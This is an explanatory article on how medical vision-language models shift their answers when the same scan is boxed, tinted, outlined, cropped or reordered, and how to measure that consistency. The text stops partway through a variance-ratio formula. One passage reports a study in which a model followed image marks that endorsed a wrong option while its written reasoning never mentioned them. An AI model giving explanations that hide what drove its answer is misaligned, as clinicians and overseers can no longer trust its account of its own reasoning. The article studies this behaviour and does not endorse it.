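# How medical vision-language models change their answers when the same image is marked or framed differently

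## Medical image questions and the ways a region can be shown

A medical vision-language model is a program that takes a medical image and text as input and answers in text. A doctor might give it a chest X-ray, ask "Is there fluid around the lungs?", and get the answer "Yes, on the left side." The model may answer differently if somebody draws a box around a spot in the lung, tints the spot, traces its edge, or cuts it out and enlarges it, even though the patient and the scan are the same. Some changes in the answer are reasonable, since a cropped image contains less information, but others have no medical reason.

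### Who asks, and what a question looks like

Most of these models combine an image encoder with a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical codes, and the language model uses those codes and the question to write a reply. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, distinguish this design from dual encoders such as CLIP, which only score how well an image matches a text. A dual encoder can pick the sentence that best fits an X-ray from a pool of report sentences, but it cannot write one. Findings about dual encoders therefore may not hold for models that answer questions.

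Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, a radiology test set for this task that is still in use. The set has 315 images of heads, chests and abdomens, each from a different patient and selected to be free of arrows and circles. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote the questions as if they were asking a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer. The questions are typically five to seven words long, and about half of the answers are yes or no. The most common type, 36% of the freely written questions, is about whether something is present. Many newer test sets use multiple-choice questions instead.

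The questions people ask about a medical image depend on what they can already see in it. Lau and colleagues point out that a junior trainee may ask whether there is a pneumothorax (air that has escaped between the lung and the chest wall). A senior trainee can recognise the air and wants to know how large the pocket is, because its size affects the treatment.

Patients have also started asking AI models for help with their own radiology studies, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), and they open nearly half of all radiology reports before the doctor who ordered them does. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (cited in Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). That figure covers all health questions, so the share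 who upload a scan is presumably much smaller.

Some questions reach the model through other software. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that first call a segmentation tool, a program that picks out the pixels of an organ or a lesion. The agent draws the tool's result onto the scan, then asks the vision-language model the question. The software may choose how to draw the region, and the drawing may reach the model without a doctor having looked at it.

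### From the whole image to a contour

The region of interest is the part of the image the question is about, such as a lesion or an organ. Perceptual granularity is how finely the image indicates that region. In *GMAI-MMBench*, a large set of medical image questions, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024) named four levels: whole image, box, mask and contour.

For example, one slice of a chest CT scan, a cross-section through the body, might show a 10-millimetre nodule in the upper lobe of the right lung. A nodule is a small, roundish spot of denser tissue. It may be a harmless scar or an early cancer, and the question is which is more likely. A CT slice is commonly a grid of 512 by 512 pixels, so if it spans 36 centimetres, the nodule is about 14 pixels wide.

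When shown the whole image, the model receives the slice as it came from the scanner, with no tissue covered. It can use the rest of the lung, the chest wall and any other nodules on the slice as context. But it has to find a 14-pixel nodule among blood vessels, which also look like small round spots where the slice cuts across them.

A box is an upright rectangle around the region. It shows the region's location and rough extent without changing the image inside it, but it also encloses surrounding tissue. A circle fills π/4, or 79%, of the smallest square that can hold it, so about a fifth of even the tightest box around a round nodule is other tissue. Adding a margin of 2 millimetres on every side reduces the nodule's share to 40%. The model still has to work out which of the enclosed pixels the question is about.

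A mask settles that. It records for every pixel whether it belongs to the region or not, and the usual way to show it is a mask overlay, a translucent colour laid over all the pixels that do. The overlay gives the exact extent, at some cost to the tissue itself. Software typically mixes the two like this:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × colour

Here α is the strength of the tint, between 0 and 1. At α = 0.4, a difference of 50 grey levels between a fleck of calcium and the tissue around it shrinks to 30. Calcium is one of the things radiologists look for inside a nodule, so a tint that marks the nodule also makes some of the evidence harder to see. At α = 1 the tint hides the tissue completely and becomes a covering mask, which experimenters use to hide a finding on purpose. The tint and the covering mask are easy to confuse because both are called "masks".

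A contour is a line along the edge of the region. If the region has no holes, a contour gives the same location information as a mask, because either can be made from the other by filling in the line or tracing the mask. Drawn on the image, the two cover different pixels. A contour leaves the inside clear and emphasises the shape of the edge, but it can cover a substantial part of a small region. A line two pixels wide, centred on the edge of a nodule 14 pixels across, covers about a quarter of the nodule's area. It also hides the margin, where a spiky outline would suggest cancer. Drawing the line slightly further out leaves the nodule visible but hides a ring of the surrounding lung.

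A marker is anything drawn on the image to point out a region. Huang and colleagues give their agent 12 ways to render the same mask. Besides the box, overlay and outline, these include a circle, a crosshair, an arrow, and calipers, which are paired marks at the two ends of the region's longest axis. They argue for this wide choice because markers can draw attention to a region's features as well as its location, such as the shape of its boundary with an outline or its size with calipers.

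### Crops, hidden backgrounds and slice order

Framing is how the image is cropped and laid out for the model, with or without a marker. A crop removes everything outside a chosen rectangle, and a zoom enlarges what is left. The two are usually combined, and for the nodule they might make those 14 pixels fill most of the frame. Enlarging the image adds no detail beyond what the scanner recorded, but the nodule makes up far more of what the model processes.

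Hiding the background means blacking out or blurring everything outside the region. The surrounding anatomy is lost, as in a crop, but the nodule keeps its size and position in the frame, and its position alone could support a fair guess at which lung it is in. An inset preserves the surrounding anatomy by placing an enlarged view of the region beside the unaltered image.

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, so there is also a choice of which slices to show the model. According to *XGLASS* (2026), a method for ranking CT slices by relevance, the image-text datasets that models learn from usually represent these scans as single slices that experts picked by hand. Choosing a slice already hints that something on it deserves attention. When a model receives many slices, their order is also part of the framing.

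The question has to fit the picture, so the wording changes along with the image:

| Version of the slice | Wording of the question |
|---|---|
| Whole | Is the nodule in the right upper lobe more likely benign or malignant? |
| Boxed | Is the nodule in the box more likely benign or malignant? |
| Shaded | Is the nodule in the marked area more likely benign or malignant? |
| Outlined | Is the nodule inside the outline more likely benign or malignant? |
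| Cropped | Is the nodule in this image more likely benign or malignant? |

The whole-image version gives the location in words. If a slice has two nodules, the question has no single right answer without the phrase "in the right upper lobe". The other versions rely on the marker or the crop to show the location, so their questions are worded differently. Comparing all five versions therefore involves changes to both the text and the picture, and either could cause a different answer. The box, shading and outline versions can all use a neutral phrase such as "in the marked area", which Chen and colleagues use in their question templates. This solves part of the problem because the text then stays the same across those three versions.

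Some questions, such as "What is this?", cannot be answered unless a marker on the image shows which structure is meant. The instructions for generating questions in *MIMO* (2025), a medical model that accepts boxes and dots as input, describe a user who does not know the name of a structure and points to it instead.

### When the answer should change

A presentation is one rendering of an image, including its markers and framing. An answer-preserving change alters the presentation but not the correct answer, so a reliable model should keep its answer. An evidence-removing change hides or erases the evidence for the correct answer. If a model still gives the same confident diagnosis after such a change, it must be basing that diagnosis on something other than the removed evidence.

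Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, made both kinds of change to the same scans. They used brain MRI from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half with a metastasis, a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere in the body. The models had to say which it was, or reply UNSURE. A typical scan had about 20 slices. The team reversed their order, which keeps every slice next to the same neighbours, so the diagnosis should stay the same. They also removed all the slices on which two neuroradiologists had marked tumour or the swelling around it, after which the models should reply UNSURE. To check this, a neuroradiologist read 30 of the stripped scans without knowing the diagnosis and chose UNSURE for all 30.

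Random shuffling of the slices is harder to classify than reversal, because every image is kept but the tumour no longer continues from one slice to the next. Khoramfar and colleagues treat shuffling separately, as a stress test of how models combine evidence. Similarly, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that an answer read from a mammogram should not depend on the order of the answer options in the question.

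Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the question. In *MedBLINK*, a set of simple perception tests, Bigverdi, Ikezogwo and colleagues (2025) rotated ultrasound images of the heart and asked which of three coloured dots was closest to the skin. The rotation does not affect which dot is correct. They also turned some X-rays upside down and asked whether each picture was the right way up, in which case turning the image changes the correct answer.

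A crop of the nodule needs the same care. If the question is whether the edge is smooth or spiky, a crop with a little margin keeps everything needed to answer it. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) gives instructions for writing questions of roughly this sort, which concern only what is visible in the boxed structure, such as its shape or density, and leave out its position and surroundings. The instructions also allow questions about size, which a crop can obscure. Once software has enlarged the nodule to fill the frame, a 5-millimetre nodule and a 20-millimetre one may look equally big unless the image includes a scale. Judgements such as "enlarged", which Lau and colleagues found typical of clinicians' questions about size, also need something normal to compare with.

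A model can't answer "Which lobe is the lesion in?", another question from Lau and colleagues, once the rest of the lung has been cropped out. Cropping is worse for counting questions. Bigverdi and colleagues mention that the number of nodules helps doctors estimate a Lung-RADS score, the standard grading for lung cancer screening. If a model receives only the crop and answers "one", its answer is correct for the crop but may be wrong for the patient.

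Whether a crop keeps enough evidence to tell if a nodule is benign or malignant depends on the case. If a typical pattern of calcium shows that the nodule is harmless, the crop is enough. If the nodule is suspicious because it grows into the chest wall, the crop has removed that evidence, and a changed answer is not a failing. Nobody can tell from the crop alone which situation applies, so someone qualified has to judge case by case whether the evidence survived, much as the neuroradiologist did for the stripped MRI scans.

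Adding a marker raises a different difficulty because it adds information. On the unmarked whole slice, the model has to find the nodule before judging it. A box, shaded area or outline shows where the nodule is, so the marked image is easier in that respect. If a model misses the nodule on the plain slice but classifies it correctly once it is boxed, the change is an improvement with an obvious cause, and it would be odd to count it as a fault. It is harder to excuse a model whose correct answer becomes wrong when an accurate marker is added, because the plain slice gave it enough information and the marker removed little or none of it.

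This reasoning assumes that the plain image was enough to answer the question. Huang and colleagues had three reviewers check this for 200 of their questions, and by majority vote 97.5% were answerable from the original image alone. Comparing one marker with another is an even cleaner test, because an overlay and an outline made from the same mask give the model the same help in finding the nodule. If the answers differ while the wording stays fixed, better knowledge of the location cannot explain the difference.

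## How a mark drawn on an image reaches the model's answer

A box drawn on a scan reaches a vision-language model only as changed pixel values. The model gets no separate signal that someone added the box, so it processes the box in the same way as the ribs and blood vessels around it. An encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and produces numerical codes called visual tokens. The words or word pieces of the question are called text tokens. *VLM-FO1* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that passes each region to the language model as an extra token with an index that the question can refer to, so nobody has to draw on the image. Medical models rarely have such a channel. Of the eight compared in *MEDSIGHT* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), seven take in the image only as patches.

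### Drawing and resizing

Software first paints the marker onto the image. A solid line replaces the pixels beneath it, while a tint mixes them with its colour, following the blending formula from the previous section. The tint adds the same amount of colour to two neighbouring pixels, so the difference between them is simply multiplied by (1 − α). At α = 0.4, a difference of 20 grey levels falls to 12, whatever the colour. With pure red, grey levels of 100 and 120 become (162, 60, 60) and (174, 72, 72) in the red, green and blue channels. Rounding to whole numbers then merges about 40% of pairs of adjacent grey levels, and no later step can separate them.

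The marker itself can also be hard for the model to detect. *Describe Anything* (2025), which presents a system for describing regions of everyday images, reports that drawn marks can blend into the object or the background, or cover part of the object. On medical images, *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) attributes some wrong answers to markers with very fine lines or colours that the model did not easily pick up.

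Shrinking an image to fit a model's input size can make thin lines narrower and fainter. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) used a version of the image-text matching model CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. A radiograph 2,016 pixels wide must shrink to a sixth of its width to fit, which reduces a 2-pixel line to a third of a pixel. If the software averages neighbouring pixels, a line that was 150 grey levels brighter than the lung will be at most 50 levels brighter after resizing. A line must be six pixels wide on the original to fill one pixel in the resized image.

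The order of resizing and drawing also matters. A program that resizes the image before drawing keeps its line at the full 2 pixels, so two programs with the same line-width setting can give the model quite different pictures. Some newer models are less restrictive about image size. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an open model, on comic strips of different widths, and the number of visual tokens varied with the width.

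### Cutting into patches

A 336-pixel image split into 14-pixel patches has 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Suppose a box runs from (100,100) to (200,200). Pixel 100 lies in the eighth column of patches and pixel 200 in the fifteenth, so the box spans eight columns and, likewise, eight rows. Its outline touches the 28 patches around the edge of that block, while a filled square touches all 64. The outline therefore leaves 36 patches inside the box unchanged, which is the main argument for outlining a large region rather than tinting it.

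The advantage disappears for a small lesion. The 10-millimetre nodule from the previous section was about 14 pixels wide on a 512-pixel CT slice. Resizing the slice to 336 pixels shrinks the nodule to about 9 pixels, less than the width of one patch. A box with a 2-millimetre margin is 13 pixels wide. Depending on where it falls on the grid, the box and the nodule share one, two or four patches, and each contains a piece of the line. The encoder therefore represents tissue and line in the same list of numbers. Zooming in solves this, since a nodule that fills most of the frame covers a few hundred patches, but it removes the surroundings.

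### Encoding

The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and then lets the patches exchange information, through a process known as attention. Each patch produces a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the content it passes on). The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Patch i then receives the average of all the values, weighted this way. One unit that does this is an attention head, and each layer of the network has many of them.

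Because of this exchange, an outline's effect may spread beyond its 28 patches. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) cautions that an encoder may already have mixed information across patches, so deleting some visual tokens afterwards may not remove the information from their patches. By the same reasoning, traces of a marker may appear in tokens for tissue it never touched.

Researchers often plot the weights as an attention map, a heat map of where the model "looks". The map shows a correlation. To get causal evidence, researchers can intervene by changing one thing and checking whether the answer changes. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) define visual evidence this way in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, as the regions that shift the distribution of the model's answers when altered. Attention maps and interventions can give different results. *Where To Look?* (2026), a study of image encoders, found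 tokens that strongly affected the output but often did not lie on the object in question.

An older experiment with everyday photographs used an intervention to separate two effects of a marker. Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FALIP*, had CLIP sort photographs into categories, with and without a red circle around the main object. They also tried blurring everything outside the circle. In a fourth condition they drew nothing and instead added a bonus to the attention scores of the patches in the region, so that the encoder weighted them more heavily. The percentages of photographs that CLIP sorted correctly were:

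| | Dog breeds | Bird species | ImageNet-S (919 classes) | Waterbird or landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph | 56.5 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Red circle | 52.4 | 44.2 | 62.8 | 77.5 |
| Circle, rest blurred | 51.9 | 39.1 | 53.8 | 78.1 |
| Attention steered, nothing drawn | 58.3 | 54.3 | 67.3 | 79.7 |

Directing attention to the bird didn't lower the score, but drawing the circle lowered it by ten points, so the drop came from the changed pixels. It was largest for telling 200 bird species apart, which depends on small details, and there was almost no drop for choosing between waterbirds and landbirds. A marker on a medical image might similarly interfere more with judging the edge of a nodule than with noticing the nodule, though CLIP only matches images with texts and these were photographs of animals.

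This is the best causal evidence that lost detail changes answers. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the loss to contamination of fine-grained features, but a red circle both hides detail and adds a foreign object, and the experiment cannot show which did more harm. For medical models, the evidence relies more on argument than on experiments. Chang and colleagues argue that the upper layers of CLIP-type encoders keep the general meaning of a patch and discard lesion boundaries, organ contours and tissue texture. If so, a tint that removes 40% of the contrast weakens the information that was already least likely to get through the encoder.

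A mark's unfamiliar colour may also affect the answer. Plain X-rays and CT scans are grey, so a tinted lung contains combinations of red, green and blue that unmarked scans never do. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Shtedritski and colleagues varied the colour of circles on bird photographs. Average accuracy ranged from 32.4% for yellow to 36.4% for red, and accuracy for each colour varied by four or five points with the circle's size. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports accuracy swings of up to 21% between marker styles, but the styles differed in size, shape and label placement as well as colour. Neither study isolates the effect of unfamiliarity, which would take something like a comparison of grey and coloured tints of equal strength on the same scans.

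### What training teaches a model about markers

Red did best in those tests, even though it is common in photographs and so should stand out less than purple. Shtedritski and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned about red circles from images on which people had drawn them. They took six million images from a public collection that was part of CLIP's training data, used a classifier to pick the 10,000 most likely candidates, and checked those by hand. They found 70 images with drawn annotations, about 0.001% of the six million.

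Such rare examples seem to be enough for some models to learn some markers. The team tested this by having models match the names of a bird's body parts to marked points. Averaged over sizes and colours, accuracy was 33.5% with circles, 28.3% with arrows, 24.1% with squares and 21.5% with crosses. Model size mattered more. With the best circle, the smallest standard CLIP scored 19.1% and the largest 58.2%. A model with the same design as one of the larger CLIPs, but trained on five times as many images from another collection, scored 33.9%, compared with 47.9% for that CLIP. The team suspects that the makers of the other collection filtered for attractive pictures and removed the annotated ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the two collections differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained a model without the annotated images.

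*Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (2024) found that a red circle redirected attention in CLIP encoders but did so much less in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, and in DeiT, another encoder. The attention maps suggest that sensitivity to a circle comes from training rather than from the networks' design.

Models can also associate markers with particular meanings. When Shtedritski and colleagues drew a red circle on computer-generated faces, the share that the largest CLIP model labelled as criminal or suspicious rose from 63.9% to 80.9%. They suspect that the association comes from police footage and missing-person reports in the training data. The change in labels is causal evidence that the circle affects the model's answer, but the source of the association remains a hypothesis.

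Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *From Panel to Pixel* that figures in biomedical publications frequently use arrows, brackets and colour overlays to highlight structures. Medical training sets draw heavily on this literature, but they usually pair a whole figure with its whole caption. An arrow in one panel may come with four other panels and a paragraph of text, of which only half a sentence is about the arrow. The training data for such a model therefore contains many arrows but doesn't clearly identify what each one points at.

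Yuan and colleagues built Panel2Patch, a pipeline designed to link marked regions in figures to the caption phrases that describe them. A large vision-language model splits each figure into panels, finds the markers and estimates the region that each one indicates. It then uses words such as "arrow" or "asterisk" in the caption to match phrases to regions. About 350,000 figures yielded roughly a million panels, along with the marked regions. The team trained an image-text matching model on this material and tested whether it could find the correct text for a boxed region. The correct text was among the top ten results 23.7% of the time after training on panels alone, 25.7% after training on regions alone, and 27.7% after training on figures, panels and regions together.

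Because the experiment changed the training data, its result is causal evidence that pairing regions with text more clearly improves region matching, though only by a few points. The result does not show whether a question-answering model trained this way would correctly read an arrow on a new scan. Researchers have also trained question-answering models directly on marked images. An early example is *ViP-LLaVA* (2023), which was built to understand arbitrary markers. In its tests, GPT-4V, then a leading model, sometimes got an object's location wrong.

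### Connecting "the box" to the box

The visual tokens enter the language model alongside the words of the question. If the question is "Is the nodule in the box more likely benign or malignant?", the model has to connect the word "box" with the tokens that contain the box's lines and then retrieve information about what is inside it.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a very similar connection in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They showed the model strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They ran it on two strips with different questions, then copied internal values from the first run into the second. They chose the pairs so that the second run's answer would depend on what kind of information was copied. If the copied values contained the first run's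 answer, the second run would give that letter. If they contained only a location, it would give the letter at that location in its own strip.

The connection has three stages. At the word "star", a few heads compare the request with the image and select a location. When the researchers copied the output of 16 such heads from one run into another, the second run read from the first run's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 random heads from the same layers. Other heads then carry the location to the point where the answer begins. When the researchers blocked 16 of these, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. A last group of heads reads the letter at that location.

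A letter inside a star is a good stand-in for a lesion inside a box, and this experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to showing how a model follows a drawn marker. When Gandikota and colleagues copied only the queries of the relevant heads, the model looked for the first run's shape in its own strip (81.0% of cases). When they copied only the image keys, it looked for its own shape in the first run's layout (83.1%). This suggests that the match needs both a clear query and a matching feature in the image, and can fail if either is missing. A phrase like "the marked area" may be too vague to produce a clear query, and an outline a third of a pixel wide may leave nothing to match. These are inferences from clean, synthetic strips, and the team extended its tests to photographs but not to scans.

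Other interventions confirm that small sets of heads control which region an answer is about. Gandikota and Bau picked 100 of the 1,152 heads in the same model and forced them to attend to one panel of a six-panel comic strip. The answer then described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Forcing random heads did not redirect the answer, and forcing all of them produced gibberish. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, switched heads off instead. Across eleven models, disabling just 20 heads cut accuracy at locating a described object by up to 80 percentage points. The models still replied in the correct format but put the box in the wrong place. In a medical setting, that kind of failure would be hard to notice because the answer would still read fluently.

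*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places the decisive heads in the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA and the middle-to-late layers of InternVL, two families of open models. Gandikota and Bau found no comparable heads in some models trained with a frozen image encoder. When an image contains several objects, models can also attach a feature to the wrong one. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) links such errors to the internal position codes that models use to tell objects apart. A slice with one red box and one green box could lead to this kind of error.

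For medical images, the evidence that models miss the right region comes mostly from attention maps. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* covers eight medical models and about 28,000 questions about known regions. It uses an attention ratio, which is the share of attention inside the correct box divided by the share of the image that the box covers. If a box covers 64 of 576 patches, or 11%, and receives 22% of the attention, the ratio is 2. All eight models had lower ratios on medical images than on everyday photographs. LLaVA-v1.5, a general model that does well on photographs, also did badly on the scans, so medical training was not the cause.

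However, a low ratio on a scan may partly reflect attention patterns unrelated to the lesion. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that attention in several models concentrates at the corners and borders of the image, where there is rarely anything relevant, so the patch with the most attention usually lies outside the region that people had marked as important. *Tinted Frames* (2026) also reports less attention to the relevant region for multiple-choice and yes/no questions than for open ones. Suppressing attention to irrelevant areas improved the medical models' accuracy on six test sets, which is some evidence that misplaced attention causes errors. But this result concerns finding a region in general. That models specifically fail to connect "the box" in a question with a box drawn on a scan remains a plausible hypothesis.

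### Choosing the answer

At the end of the chain, the language model gives every possible next token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. For two options A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = exp(score of A − score of B)

If the model puts A at 52% and B at 48%, the scores behind those probabilities differ by only 0.08. At 95% and 5%, they differ by 2.94. A shift of 0.1 toward B would reverse the first answer but barely affect the second. Small shifts from a marker should therefore change answers mainly on questions where the model was already undecided. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, so a close answer can change even without a marker.

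A marker can also push a model towards a particular option. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option, without changing the polygon. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed option in 44 of 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without the marks. In 40 of these, its written reasoning never mentioned the marks, so a model's explanation is a poor way to tell whether a marker influenced its answer. The newer Qwen3.5-9B chose the endorsed option in only 8 of 48 scenes.

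The last candidate cause is reliance on prior knowledge, where a model answers from what is usual and makes little use of the image. Evidence for this comes from experiments that remove or alter the image. *Seeing without Looking* found that accuracy on general test sets fell to near chance without an image, but dropped surprisingly little when the image was heavily blacked out or blurred. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine.

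On its own, though, this habit would make answers more stable, because a model that ignores the image would also ignore a box drawn on it. The habit can explain a changed answer only if the marker changes what the model treats as likely. Arrows in published figures usually point to a notable finding, so a model might learn to take any marker as a sign of disease. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* gives a consistent example, in which the model could wrongly answer "Yes" when asked whether a marked image with no abnormality contained one.

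Asking the model to reason step by step does not reliably correct such errors. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. They argue that the reasoning can build on an uncertain initial reading of the image and make it worse.

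## Measuring whether answers agree across presentations

A model might answer 70% of questions correctly when a box marks the lesion, and also 70% when a mask overlay marks it. It may have answered the same questions correctly both times, or it may have gained some and lost just as many. The two percentages are the same either way, so researchers have to compare the answers question by question to measure consistency.

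### The paired design

In a paired design, the model receives the same cases under every presentation. Only the presentation varies, while the question's meaning, the answer options, their order and the model's settings stay fixed. If researchers instead boxed the lesions of one group of patients and tinted those of another, accuracy could differ because one group had harder scans.

Both markers should come from the same segmentation, so that they indicate the same region. Each question also needs a new conversation, since a model may just repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context. Researchers need the unmarked image and the region's coordinates to draw new markers, and *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* recommends that makers of test sets publish both.

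### A worked example with 200 cases

With two presentations, every case falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented test of 200 cases:

| | Right with mask | Wrong with mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with box | a = 110 | b = 30 | 140 |
| Wrong with box | c = 30 | d = 30 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | N = 200 |

The usual measures follow from these counts, except for the flip rate, which also requires the answers themselves:

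| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference, box minus mask | (b − c) / N | 0 |
| Flip rate | cases with different answers / N | 30% to 45% |
| Correct-to-wrong rate, box to mask | b / (a + b) | 21% |
| Wrong-to-correct rate, box to mask | c / (c + d) | 50% |
| Consistent accuracy | a / N | 55% |
| Worst-presentation accuracy | smaller of (a + b) / N and (a + c) / N | 70% |
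| Cohen's kappa on correctness | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.29 |

Correctness changed in 60 cases, or 30%, but accuracy stayed the same because 30 gains cancelled 30 losses. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found the same pattern in four real models. Rewording questions about pathology slides caused no measurable change in accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed.

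The flip rate is the share of answers that change, so it can be measured without an answer key. For yes/no questions it would be exactly 30% here, because each question has only one wrong answer. With more options, the model may give two different wrong answers in some of the 30 cases it never got right, which could raise the rate to as much as 45%. If it picked at random among three wrong options each time, its answers would differ in about 20 of those 30 cases, for a flip rate of 40%.

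The correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct rates show whether the changes help or harm, which a flip rate doesn't. Versions of these two rates appear in *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment on whether chatbots change their answers when challenged. The rates have different denominators, so in the example 21% and 50% both represent 30 cases. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the mask does more good than harm.

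Consistent accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right with every marker tested. It can be low because the model is inconsistent or because it is inaccurate. A model that got the same 110 cases right each time and no others would also score 55%, so researchers should report ordinary accuracy alongside it. Consistent accuracy can fall but not rise as researchers add presentations, which makes a score from three markers hard to compare with a score from ten.

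Worst-presentation accuracy is the model's accuracy with the marker that gives the lowest score. It suits a hospital that has settled on one marker style and wants to know how bad that choice could be, but it doesn't show whether the model gets different cases right with different markers. It also tends to be lower when there are many presentations, purely by chance. With 16 equally good markers, 200 cases, a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the lowest score would be around 64%.

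### Kappa and McNemar's test

Two presentations will agree on many cases by chance if the model is usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Applied to correctness, pₒ is the observed share of cases that are right both times or wrong both times, which is 140/200 = 0.70. The expected share, pₑ, assumes that success with the box reveals nothing about success with the mask:

pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

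κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

Chance alone would produce 116 agreements out of 200. The model's answers agreed 140 times, which is 29% of the way from chance to perfect consistency.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa in this way to test whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa, when both accuracies are equal, as the probability that a result in one set is copied from the other set rather than drawn independently. The agreement in the example is therefore what we would expect if the mask result were copied from the box result in 29% of cases and drawn independently in the rest.

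Kappa is hard to interpret when accuracies are unequal or extreme. It can't be high if the accuracies differ a lot. If the model is always right with the box, kappa is zero for any lower accuracy with the mask. If it is always right with both, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. Klein and colleagues found that a 95% interval can span about 0.2 even with 400 trials. For the 200 cases here, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.43.

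McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. It uses only the cases where correctness changed:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b and c both at 30, the test statistic is zero and the test finds no difference. If the 60 changed cases had split 45 to 15, the statistic would be 15, with a p-value of about 0.0001, even though the amount of disagreement would be the same. The test compares accuracies and does not measure disagreement, so a non-significant result is no evidence that a model is consistent.

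### More than two presentations

A flip rate over several presentations can be either the share of cases in which any presentation changes the answer or the average flip rate across all pairs of presentations. The any-change rate grows with the number of presentations. If each of five alternative presentations independently changed 10% of answers, the answer would change at least once in 41% of cases.

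Accuracy also limits how high the any-change rate can go. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive the limit for reordered answer options, and the argument carries over to markers. A case that flips must include at least one wrong answer, so with P presentations and average accuracy A,

any-change rate ≤ P × (1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy under each of two markers can flip its answer on at most 10% of cases, while a model with 70% accuracy under each could flip on up to 60%. A low flip rate may therefore just reflect high accuracy.

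Another approach summarises how much the scores vary. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, introduced V2R-Bench, which changes the position, size, rotation and background of everyday objects and arrows. Its performance consistency is

C = 1 − standard deviation of the task score across variations

If the score is accuracy, the 200-case example gets a perfect C of 1, because accuracy is 70% both times. V2R-Bench also compares the written answers. Embedding stability converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity over all pairs of answers. Token stability divides the number of tokens that two answers share by the number that appear in either, then averages this ratio over all pairs.

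These measures can give a high score to a model that is wrong in the same way every time. In V2R-Bench's results, which are now dated, Phi-3-Vision got a combined robustness score of 100% under rotation while recognising only 1.8% of the objects. GPT-4o got the same robustness score with 29.8% accuracy.

### Uncertainty and the variance ratio

The paired bootstrap estimates how much the results would vary with a different sample of 200 patients. A program draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each case's box and mask answers together, calculates the difference in accuracy between the two, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If several questions concern the same patient, the program should draw patients instead of questions.

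In the example, the interval for the accuracy difference runs from about −7.6 to +7.6 percentage points, and the same draws give an interval of roughly 24% to 36% for the share of cases whose correctness changes. Drawing the box and mask answers separately would widen the accuracy interval to about 9 points either way. The test therefore clearly shows disagreement, but the data can't rule out an accuracy difference of several points in either direction.

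*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* also uses the bootstrap for a ratio of marker-induced variance to sampling variance:

R = variance of the accuracy difference between markers / variance of accuracy with the default marker

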